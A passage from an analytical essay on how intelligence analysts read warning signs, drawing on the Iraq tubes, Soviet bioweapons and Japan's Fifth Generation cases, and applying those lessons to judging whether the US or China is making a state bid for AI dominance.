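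The CIA's view prevailed. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and most of them called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence". President Bush and other senior officials publicly described the tubes as centrifuge parts. The United States invaded Iraq the following March.

After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had essentially ended its centrifuge work in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. A US presidential commission that examined the agencies' mistake reported in 2005 that analysts had considered the rocket explanation but rejected it without checking it properly.

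The tubes had the same alloy and exact dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated the measurements in August 2001, but the two main rocket analysts at the US Army centre specialising in such weapons did not know them. The centre judged the tube walls too thick for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and in 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency refused, saying it already knew what the tubes were for.

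Everyone agreed that Iraq could use the tubes to enrich uranium, and many analysts treated this as evidence that it intended to. But the tubes were poorly suited to enrichment. A centrifuge built with them would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of Iraq's earlier prototype, so Iraq would have had to run 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly developing nuclear weapons had ever operated.

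Analysts made other details fit too. In the estimate, they treated the high price Iraq had paid, up to $17.50 per tube, as a sign of how much the tubes mattered. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 per tube, even without Iraq's strict specifications. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. The commission concluded that some analysts had made the centrifuge theory impossible to disprove, because they counted even contrary evidence in its favour.

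Iraq's specifications did look suspicious, because they demanded more precision than simple rockets seemed to need while Iraq was accepting rougher tubes made at home. The post-war investigators traced this partly to fear. The head of Iraq's military industries made unreasonable demands, and engineers who could not work out why their rockets were inaccurate tightened the specifications, partly to look effective. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed this, but the Energy Department did point out that inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy somebody else's design.

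The agencies had good reason to suspect Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that its nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had believed, and they did not want to be fooled again. The commission accepted that a secret programme was a reasonable hypothesis, but found that the agencies had come to presume it existed. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but it criticised the analysts for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

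### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing and producing biological weapons but allows work on germs for peaceful and protective purposes. While officially complying, the Soviet government built a huge weapons programme, partly inside institutes that appeared to do civilian research. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) describes a network of laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation called Biopreparat. Its several thousand scientists and technicians worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and Ebola.

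Outsiders saw very little of this. The clearest sign was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Spectator (1993) recounts that the CIA blamed weapons research and the Kremlin denied it. Soviet officials said people had eaten contaminated meat, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock.

The CIA was right about Sverdlovsk, as the Russian president later admitted. But the anthrax had escaped from a military site, so even the analysts who were right had learned little about the civilian institutes. They learned much more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of those institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

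Western agencies had therefore suspected a programme but had not realised how large it was. Most of the institutes appeared to be doing medical and commercial work, and analysts had no easy way to tell that this explanation was wrong. A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria to make a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon, and some of the institutes did make medical products. The American commission that examined the aluminium tubes also looked at biological weapons, and concluded that most of the agencies' traditional ways of collecting intelligence were of little or no use against them.

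Some questions remained even after a witness came forward. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) presents internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the programme while rebuffing British and American protests. A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, brought more details in 1992. Yet even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearances to know about top-level decisions, such as how the military planned to use the weapons, so outsiders could learn what the laboratories were making years before they learned its purpose.

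### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

*A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) records that Japan announced a national project in October 1981 to develop "Fifth Generation Computer Systems" for the 1990s. The ten-year project began in 1982 under Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, and most of its researchers came from private companies. They hoped to build machines that could reason, using many processors at once. The project was one of several such efforts. Slides from January 1983 in CIA files (1983) list three national computing projects and say that the Japanese government and computer industry wanted to lead the world in supercomputers.

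Many Americans found this alarming because Japanese firms were overtaking American ones in memory chips and might do the same in computers. In 1983, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a popular book that presented the project as a challenge to the whole world and called for a national response. American computing specialists widely agreed that their country had to remain dominant in the field for national security. Some were also grateful to the Japanese for drawing attention to it.

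A group of American companies set up a joint research venture called MCC, which *Project START* lists alongside ESPRIT in Europe and Alvey in Britain as a response to "Japan's challenge". In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, call a quest for machine intelligence. It cost about a billion dollars over the next ten years, and its goals included a vehicle that could drive itself and a computer assistant for fighter pilots. The Japanese project helped DARPA make its case to Congress, but it was not the only cause of the initiative. DARPA had its own military uses for the technology and had been funding AI research for two decades.

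Japan's Fifth Generation project fell well short of its goals. According to a June 1992 news report from Tokyo, reproduced by San José State University, Japan had spent $400 million without producing the technology its computer industry wanted. The government offered to give the software away to anyone, including foreigners. Philip Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the project's main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research.

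Commercial competition was the better explanation for the project, and it was public from the start. Japan wanted to lead the world in computing, and Americans were right to take this seriously as an industrial threat. But an announced goal is poor evidence that anyone can reach it. A foreign analyst would have had more reason to suspect the American programme of being a bid for dominance, because only it had a military sponsor and military goals. Its supporters could truthfully have said that they were responding to a rival.

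This false alarm was much less harmful than the one over Iraq. It brought funding for a lot of useful research, which is one reason few people at the time had much interest in correcting it.

### What made the difference

Flerov could learn something from silence because he knew how much physicists had been publishing before it began. He also knew that scientists badly want to publish, so only a strong reason would stop them all at once. (AI companies have commercial reasons for silence that university physicists in 1940 did not.) The CIA drew a much weaker inference from silence in Iraq. It told policymakers that it had so little information partly because Iraq was good at hiding things, but it would also have had little information if Iraq had no nuclear programme. Outsiders could not have used Flerov's method to find Biopreparat's weapons work, which was secret from the beginning, so they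 would not have seen any publishing stop.

Equipment was most informative when it suited one possible use much better than the others. Analysts needed to ask both whether Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes and how likely it was to order those exact tubes if it wanted rockets. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the order was under each aim, and it would have pointed strongly to rockets. It would have helped less with a Soviet laboratory's fermentation tanks, which suited vaccines and weapons almost equally well. AI chips are more like the tanks, because they suit both ordinary AI development and a bid for dominance.

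RYaN shows most clearly how a list of warning signs can lead its users to see what they are looking for. A list directs attention to some facts and away from others, and the KGB seems not to have kept an equally long list of signs that the West was not about to attack. Counting the cars at the White House on a few hundred ordinary evenings would have helped by showing what was normal. The American analysts of Iraq made the same kind of mistake without a formal list, because of a single strong expectation.

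In both cases, the expectation came partly from an earlier failure. The Soviet Union had missed the German attack in 1941, and the United States had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. It is sensible to raise one's estimate of a danger after missing it once, but people who do so may also lower their standard of evidence, which corrects for the same failure twice. A government that discovered it had overlooked one secret AI project would probably be too quick to conclude that it had found another.

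Insiders often provided better evidence than any outward sign. Soviet spies obtained the Maud report, and Pasechnik described laboratories where he had worked. But insiders can lie. Almost everything American intelligence believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts believed him because his stories matched what they already thought. The commission also noticed that daily briefings to a president on one subject can seem to confirm one another even if they all come from the same source.

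Five famous cases can't show how often warning signs work. People remember Flerov because he was right. If another physicist wrote to Stalin about papers that had vanished only because everybody had lost interest in the subject, we probably wouldn't know about it. Inquiries and declassified files are also far more common after disasters than after an analyst checks a strange shipment and correctly decides that it is harmless. The most successful secret programmes are missing as well, because nobody outside them has found out yet.

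## What warning lists exist for advanced AI, and how have they done?

No public list of warning signs for an AI dominance bid seems to exist. The closest are lists for tracking a country's progress towards AGI. Most of their entries would help an analyst judge how advanced a programme is, but not its purpose. These lists have a mixed record even on judging progress, which is easier than judging purpose.

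### A watchboard for Chinese AI

The most detailed public attempt at a warning list comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype "watchboard" that applies indications and warning to China's work on "general AI", meaning software that can act by itself in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it thinks like a person.

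The database started with about 30 Chinese organisations in three fields: mainstream machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. It grew to include speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes and people who had written relevant journal papers. It records who works where and who writes papers with whom. Software searches the database, a large collection of scholarly papers and the internet for 100 to 200 keywords in English and Chinese, from "lifelong learning" to "intelligence explosion". A match produces an alert, and a human analyst decides whether it matters.

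The keywords are one of three lists. The other two contain about 20 research topics and about 30 general signs. The general signs include "black" (secret) AI programs, concentrations of compute, hacks of technology firms, and the "disappearance" of significant researchers or lines of research, which is what alerted Flerov. They also include an "uptick in non-human primate production", presumably because China would need monkeys to test brain implants.

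The list also includes "expressions of intent", which a note defines to cover government announcements and budgets, statements by scientists, company claims and third-party statements. In context, the intent is to build general AI. Many companies announce that goal because it attracts investors and staff, so an announcement is weak evidence of purpose. An analyst in Beijing who applied the same list to American laboratories would get constant alerts.

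A few entries are relevant to what a programme is for: secret programmes, suspicious purchases by China's security ministries, research at universities close to the defence industry, and talk of a "singleton", meaning a single power with no rivals left. An alert for any of these should interest an analyst much more than one for "algorithmic advances", but the list is alphabetical and gives every entry the same weight.

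The list also includes AI safety research. In another note, Hannas and colleagues suggest that China might join international safety projects to win trust and encourage monitors "to look the other way". That is possible, but it is uncomfortably similar to the KGB's view of museum repairs. If analysts treat safety research as a sign of progress and safety cooperation as a possible cover, almost no responsible action by a laboratory would make them less suspicious.

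Hannas and colleagues were not looking for a bid for dominance. They thought China had no stronger motive than half a dozen other states to harm the United States with advanced AI. They chose China partly because its government had declared it would lead the world in AI by 2030 and partly, as they admit, because projects about China are easier to fund. They also hoped good data would prevent a panic like the one over the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the United States.

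### Why AI is harder to watch than a weapons programme

Analysts had lists of indicators for weapons of mass destruction, but Hannas and colleagues found no equivalent for general AI, because experts did not agree on what the goal was and there was no earlier case to work from. Nobody knew which technical route would succeed, whether progress would be smooth or sudden, or how to measure it.

Developing general AI also involves no unmistakable physical process. In a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a former Pentagon official points out that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures. The official also recalls seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular American book about machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during his New Year speech in 2018. Pentagon leaders took it as "a very clear sign" of what was at stake. The book was fairly good evidence that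 Xi wanted people to know he was interested in AI, but a president who only wanted to encourage his country's software industry could have put it there too.

Hannas and colleagues had to guess where to look because there was no agreed route to advanced AI. Two of their three fields concerned the brain, but the models that later surprised governments came from mainstream machine learning. The team expected to miss things, and wrote that a transformative development might be happening in a provincial laboratory or "hiding in plain sight".

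### Xiamen and Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues report one success and one failure from their early trials. The success was at Xiamen University in China, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had led a project to build an artificial brain. The project ended in about 2010, and a 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects dropped the university from its list.

In 2021 the CSET researchers searched their database and the internet and found signs of new work. Xiamen had opened an AI institute with an unusually high number of tenured and tenure-track posts. One of its professors said that solving "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of AI systems to lose old skills as they learn new ones, was the "key to AGI". University staff had also written papers with organisations known to be working on AGI or expected to: 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences'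 Institute of Automation and 11 with Alibaba. The number of papers on AGI topics had dropped only temporarily after de Garis's project ended.

However, the researchers did not find a "hot" AGI programme at Xiamen. They called this "likely a distinction without a difference", which seems hasty. As they acknowledge, the joint papers show only that people collaborate. It would help to know how many papers researchers at a similar Chinese university write with the same five organisations, since these are among China's biggest employers of AI researchers. The searches showed that a university thought to have left the field was probably back in it, which is a useful but modest finding.

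Hannas and colleagues missed the opening of an AI computing centre in Wuhan, a large city in central China, in May 2021, and only later realised how important the city had become. The same month, Huawei, the Institute of Automation and a local development zone announced plans for a "general artificial intelligence platform" there. In July the institute announced a model that would use the centre's computers to combine images, text and sound.

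The researchers had already seen several clues. In a ranking of Chinese organisations by AI papers published in Chinese journals in 2020, a school at Wuhan University came second, with 1,249 papers, and two other Wuhan universities were in the top 20. The school had ranked first in 2015. The researchers had also collected data on 118 government grants for brain-related AI projects, which averaged about $116,000. Two professors in Wuhan had received grants of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, which the researchers left out of their totals because they were so large.

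Grabo's rule about keeping odd facts until somebody explains them would have helped here. More software might not have helped, because the system had already collected the two grants and the analysts set them aside.

China has moved sensitive research inland since the 1950s, so Hannas and colleagues thought that a big AI project in the provinces deserved attention. But the partners in the Wuhan project announced it themselves, and a city that wanted high-technology jobs would have done much the same. Analysts who found the project earlier would have known more about Chinese AI, but not whether the government was making a bid for dominance.

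Two examples chosen by the people who built the system can't show how well it works. The most useful missing figure is the number of false alarms.

### DeepSeek and the surprise of 2026

The hedge fund High-Flyer started DeepSeek in 2023, so a database built in 2022 could not have included the company. In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1. It said that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests and that both of its models had cost far less to develop than the leading American ones. Within days, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised.

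*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that American intelligence should have been better prepared. Chinese newspapers and magazines had been publishing glowing profiles of DeepSeek since 2023 that described its pursuit of AGI and its "massive" new office of 1,950 square metres. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about its abilities several times. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

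According to the article, analysts trying to pick out DeepSeek beforehand from China's huge number of technology companies could have started with Chinese policy. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards the cost of compute, the largest scheme of its kind in the country. Analysts who knew this would have had a reason to watch companies there.

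This answers only part of the objection. Hangzhou has many technology companies, and an office of 1,950 square metres stands out mainly to people who already know that DeepSeek became famous. The SemiAnalysis articles are better evidence because they show that specialists had singled out DeepSeek before then. An intelligence service that read them could have told officials that the company was worth watching.

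It is also possible that one did. Most of the agencies' work is classified, so outsiders can't tell what they knew. The officials' surprise suggests that nobody gave them a persuasive warning, which is a failure by Proctor's standard. But the failure could have been in collecting the facts, interpreting them or getting a busy person to read them. The Cipher Brief article infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. That is plausible, but the officials would have been about as surprised if a good report had gone unread.

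Whoever was at fault failed to predict a capability. DeepSeek let anyone download its models' weights, which would be an unusual first step in a bid for lasting advantage. An analyst who had predicted R1 exactly would have known that a Chinese company could build an excellent model cheaply, but would still have had to work out whether the Chinese government wanted to use it to dominate anyone.

Intelligence agencies underestimated foreign developers again in 2026. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Chinese and Japanese models had approached the leading American ones sooner and more closely than the agencies expected. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one leaderboard and cost about a fifth as much to run. Japan's Sakana AI had launched Fugu Ultra, which switches between other companies' publicly available models, and said it could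 match Mythos, a powerful model from the American laboratory Anthropic. That week the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away.

Outsiders can't tell how wrong the agencies' earlier forecasts were without seeing them. But the reporting suggests the agencies could have missed that developers who use or copy other companies' models can get further than their own compute would indicate. Fugu Ultra depends on models that other companies trained, so the number of chips in Japan would have been a poor guide to its abilities. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of training their models on millions of exchanges with its own model, Claude.

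Japan is also a good test of what these signs mean. Its progress surprised the agencies as China's did, but probably few people in Washington suspected Tokyo of planning to dominate the world, though some had during the Fifth Generation project. Nothing about the models themselves justified treating the two countries differently, so people in Washington were relying on what they knew about Japan's government and alliances.

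### RAND's indicators and the case against trip wires

A newer list covers AI progress in general rather than in a single country. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments monitor five areas, each related to a question on which forecasters disagree or to a security concern.

| Area | What to watch | What it would help to show |
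|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that models can't pass by memorising | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
| R&D automation | The share of AI research and engineering that AI largely does itself | Whether AI could greatly speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and use of AI beyond pilot projects | How quickly new abilities change the economy |
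| Compute investment | The cost of training runs, and whether spending more still gives better models | Whether the present approach is running out |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Whether models can carry out dangerous tasks as well as describe them |

All five measure what AI can do or what people are spending on it. The last comes closest to revealing a purpose, but a model that finds software flaws helps defenders as much as attackers. R&D automation matters most for warning time, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect a bid to depend on it, but it is hard to see from outside. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to measure it themselves, and think outsiders working from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

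The table is meant to help governments follow the technology, so faulting it for this would be unfair. The danger is that somebody will use it to judge a rival's intentions.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating the indicators as "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts find it hard to set a meaningful threshold in advance, and they argue about its significance once a model has crossed it. The right response also depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

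Setting thresholds early and publicly also has advantages. A government can't quietly move them later, and a rival knows which lines to avoid crossing. Sarma and colleagues partly agree. They recommend "clear reassessment triggers", such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or doing more than half of AI research. Meeting one of these triggers would oblige officials to reconsider their plans, but wouldn't commit them to any particular action.

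That seems like the right compromise, because a company can cross any of these thresholds by building a better product, and under MAIM the automatic response might be sabotage.

CNAS, in its August 2026 report on superpowers and AGI, calls for a "technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI" as well as important performance thresholds. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies find ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. Tracking both inputs and performance is better than tracking either alone, because a model that performs far better than expected from its developer's compute is a clue that the developer has borrowed something, found a more efficient method or hidden some chips. But CNAS also accepts that the arrival of AGI might be neither distinct nor observable, in which case there may be no obvious threshold to watch for.

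Neither measure would show what the AGI was for. CNAS had to interpret China's policies and politics separately to judge whether it was pursuing AGI at all, and found mixed evidence. The same report advises Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If officials had only inputs and thresholds to work with in that exercise, they would be practising a response to capability alone.

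RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises six sessions of an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They did not have to interpret any warning signs, because at the start they were given intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. This is reasonable for practising policymaking, but real analysts would probably have to infer such a decision from budgets, building sites and missing researchers. They would also need to find out what the Party wanted the AGI for.

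### Official orders to watch rivals

The clearest public order to watch for a rival's AGI programme is Section 1535 of the annual US defence law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026. The committee must assess the "technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectories" of America's adversaries in AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

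The word "doctrinal" extends this order slightly beyond capability, since military doctrine sets out how a state expects to use its forces. But a plan for using AI on the battlefield falls far short of a plan for permanent dominance, and most armies will soon have battlefield plans.

The committee may not get far. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it existed, although the Pentagon did not have to announce it, so this is weak evidence. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. Its members, who include the second-highest official in the Pentagon, also have many other duties.

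Other American documents are vaguer or have a different purpose. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects" that might affect national security, as IAPS, another think tank, noted. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 is mostly about America's own use of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum's orders on how defence and intelligence agencies should buy, deploy and secure AI systems and find staff for them.

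American agencies were paying attention to China by then. In their public threat assessment of March 2026, they called it "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In the previous year's assessment, they had described a Chinese strategy to replace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030". A country could achieve that by selling popular models abroad, so the ambition does not amount to a bid for dominance.

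No comparable British or Chinese order to look for a rival's AGI programme seems to be public, though Britain joined the Five Eyes warning. China has little need for a new order because it already collects foreign scientific and technical information on a large scale. Hannas and colleagues report that its open-source collection network dates from 1958, has about 100,000 staff and focuses on the United States. By comparison, they proposed a team of 11 for the American watchboard. But they describe the Chinese network as more of a "siphon" for useful technology than an early-warning system. Its staff look for American methods worth copying, so they will learn a great deal about how good American models are but have little reason to ask why anyone is building them.

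## Does state control of AI laboratories signal a bid?

A bid for AI dominance needs a government behind it, so a state with no influence over its AI laboratories couldn't be making one, however good their models were. The United States and China both have some influence over their laboratories, so analysts in each country have to judge how much control the other government has and why it wants that control.

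State control of AI laboratories comes in degrees, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme. The word "nationalisation" obscures this because it suggests that a government either owns a company or leaves it alone. It is more useful to ask who holds a model, who may use it and who decides when to release it. Share ownership is a poor guide to that authority, since a government could gain most of it without buying shares, or own a tenth of a company and have none.

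### Six steps towards control

The table lists six steps that an outsider might see, and describes how each would probably look in a bid and under the five rival explanations. The entries are educated guesses.

| Step | Dominance bid | Commerce | Theft | Safety or misuse | Hedging | Domestic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Large orders for research the state chooses | Ordinary sales | Secure versions for officials | Paid testing | Defensive tools | Surveillance or censorship tools |
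| Government equity | A controlling share or a veto | Money for expansion | Power to block foreign investors | A vote on risky releases | Support for a firm that is behind | A way to discipline managers |
| Compelled priority for state orders | Chips and engineers moved to one goal indefinitely | Unlikely | Security equipment only | Urgent repairs after an incident | Likely after a rival's breakthrough | Likely during unrest |
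| State officials inside firms | Officials who set research goals | Former officials who help win contracts | Spy-catchers | Inspectors | Military liaison staff | Political overseers |
| Merger into one project | The best people and chips under one command | Unlikely unless firms are failing | Fewer sites to guard | One careful project instead of a race | Likely if a rival is ahead | Fewer firms to supervise |
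| Outright ownership | Likely if firms resist | Rescue of a bankrupt firm | Possible after a serious theft | Possible after an accident | Likely in wartime | Removal of a disobedient owner |

Contracts are the weakest sign, because governments also sign them for routine work such as paperwork. Compelled priority means that a company must fill the state's orders before anyone else's. American presidents have had the power to require this since 1950 under the Defense Production Act. In 2023 the Biden administration used the same law to make developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters. An order that took chips away from paying customers would be a much stronger sign of a bid than that reporting requirement.

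Commercial motives don't explain a merger of laboratories well, since companies don't normally hand their best engineers to a competitor. State ownership may be less informative than a merger, though it sounds more drastic, because a government could own five laboratories and let them compete, or combine the work of five private ones.

The Cairo Review expects Washington to move gradually. Officials would first demand information about models, then attach conditions to their release, then bring the laboratories into classified work and give them priority for chips and electricity. They would seriously consider seizing a company only if all these steps failed or a crisis struck.

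### American steps, seen from Beijing

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the commission described the programme's purpose as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project put scientists and factories under military command, in secret, and produced a weapon, so the comparison makes it easy to read the proposal as a bid for dominance.

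The commission only advises Congress, and it stressed partnership with companies. But Beijing regards it as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, according to Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese technology quoted in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). An analyst who shares that view will give the recommendation more weight than most people in Washington would.

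A year later, in November 2025, President Trump made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project in an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform for AI research. An analyst in Beijing would certainly notice that the department also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. However, a shared platform for scientists does not put OpenAI and Google under one command. The comparison is better evidence of how important Trump wanted the mission to sound than of its purpose.

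The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is harder to interpret. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge threw out one designation as unlawful retaliation. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

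The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's principles stop it once AI becomes strategically vital. That fairly describes what the Pentagon wanted, but its methods do not look much like a bid for dominance. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes its plan to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work. A government trying to pool its country's best AI would hardly drop one of the leading suppliers. The government also had to argue its case before four judges, which would not have been necessary if it had full control.

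Anthropic also had engineers inside the National Security Agency, which belongs to the same department, helping with cyber operations against China. Of the evidence about the United States, this should worry Beijing most in the short term. But it is evidence of hostile use of AI, not of a bid for dominance, because great powers spied on each other's networks long before anyone thought of gaining a permanent advantage.

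In June, Trump suggested that the US government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had argued for something similar (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Trump said this would make the American public a partner in the companies (Miami Herald, *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July. By October, Trump had ruled out nationalising the laboratories but said of buying shares, "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He added that the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel had made about $60 billion.

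None of the five rival explanations quite covers this. Trump seems to have wanted voters to share the profits, and many of his supporters were uneasy about AI. A 5% share would bring in money without letting officials choose what OpenAI works on. Analysts who overlook such motives will underestimate how often a warning sign appears when nobody is making a bid.

Washington has come closer to real control over the release of models. An executive order in June 2026 rejected licensing but set up a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine new models for 30 days before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of its powerful Mythos 5 model, because it believed somebody had bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify this. The Cairo Review describes agencies, cloud providers and White House officials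 improvising a decision that nobody clearly had the authority to make, and predicts that Beijing will see it as further proof that American laboratories belong to the national security system. The laboratories are moving in that direction, but a temporary restriction fits a safety scare better than a plan to keep the model for the state.

Trump has also intervened at Nvidia, which makes the chips that most laboratories want. In November 2026, its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after dismissing him. The board had received "input from senior levels" of the government. Observers in Beijing could conclude that the president has a say in who runs the company. But *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) also states that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up with Chinese companies and the Chinese military.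 Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. Even so, a government determined to keep advanced AI from China would have had a reason to hesitate before asking for him back.

### Chinese steps, seen from Washington

The Chinese state is involved in almost every part of Chinese AI. Companies must register their models with the authorities, the Party has its own channels into private firms, and officials can influence who gets compute. The body that supervises the largest state-owned companies is also pushing them to build more computing capacity. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little reason to seize a laboratory when it can get most of what it wants without changing who owns it.

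China's state funding is also easy to find. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April about a new $138 billion national venture capital fund whose main targets include "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). China's latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get round American export controls, above all in semiconductors. Chan described the effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like", and an American programme has also been compared to the atomic bomb project.

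US policy was a large part of the reason for China's push to make its own chips. China had wanted a strong chip industry for decades, but Chan says that US restrictions on Huawei, and then on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, greatly accelerated the effort. A country that can't buy the best chips abroad will try to make them at home, whether or not it seeks dominance.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more suspicious. In a joint report that November, it described the free distribution of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on China. An annex covers Zhipu, also called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The Cairo Review had earlier said it knew of no evidence that Chinese laboratories were deeply involved in military work, and contrasted them with American ones. Even if Zhipu does work for the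 armed forces, it would be in roughly the same position as several American companies.

Dependence on free models also gives Beijing only weak power over users, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. The committee found that Chinese developers were starting to charge for their services, as a company would after attracting many users.

A merger of laboratories is the step Washington would have the most trouble finding. Chinese laboratories compete intensely, and a takeover could drive out the engineers who make a laboratory valuable. Chinese policy documents emphasize pay, recruitment and support for private firms, which suggests that officials know about this risk.

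### The same step in two systems

Political influence over large companies is normal in China, so an analyst learns little from finding it at an AI laboratory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials would have a say in a leading laboratory's research plans in 95% of Chinese bids and in 90% of cases without a bid. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so finding this influence would raise a 5% chance of a bid to only 5.3%. If the American figures were 60% and 10%, the ratio would be 6, and the same finding would raise a 5% chance to 24%.

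The American figure could change quickly. The government already owns part of Intel and takes a cut of some Nvidia chip sales. If it got used to such arrangements, officials might influence a laboratory's plans in 30% of cases where there was no bid. The ratio would then fall to 2, and the chance of a bid after seeing the sign would be a little under 10%. An analyst in Beijing who kept using the old figure would grow more alarmed as such influence became more common, even though it would be weaker evidence of a bid.

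The lack of visible steps toward a bid is more reassuring about the United States than about China. An American bid would probably need money from Congress, and companies that objected could sue, as Anthropic did. Chinese leaders could redirect a laboratory by private instruction, which foreign analysts would not see. This makes it harder to tell whether China is making a bid, but the secrecy of its political system is not evidence of a plan.

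Both sides seem prone to confusing a country's usual way of governing with a recent decision. According to The Cairo Review, American analysts often regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. When an American chief executive compares AI to nuclear weapons, Beijing may assume that the US government is speaking through the company.

### What leaders say they want

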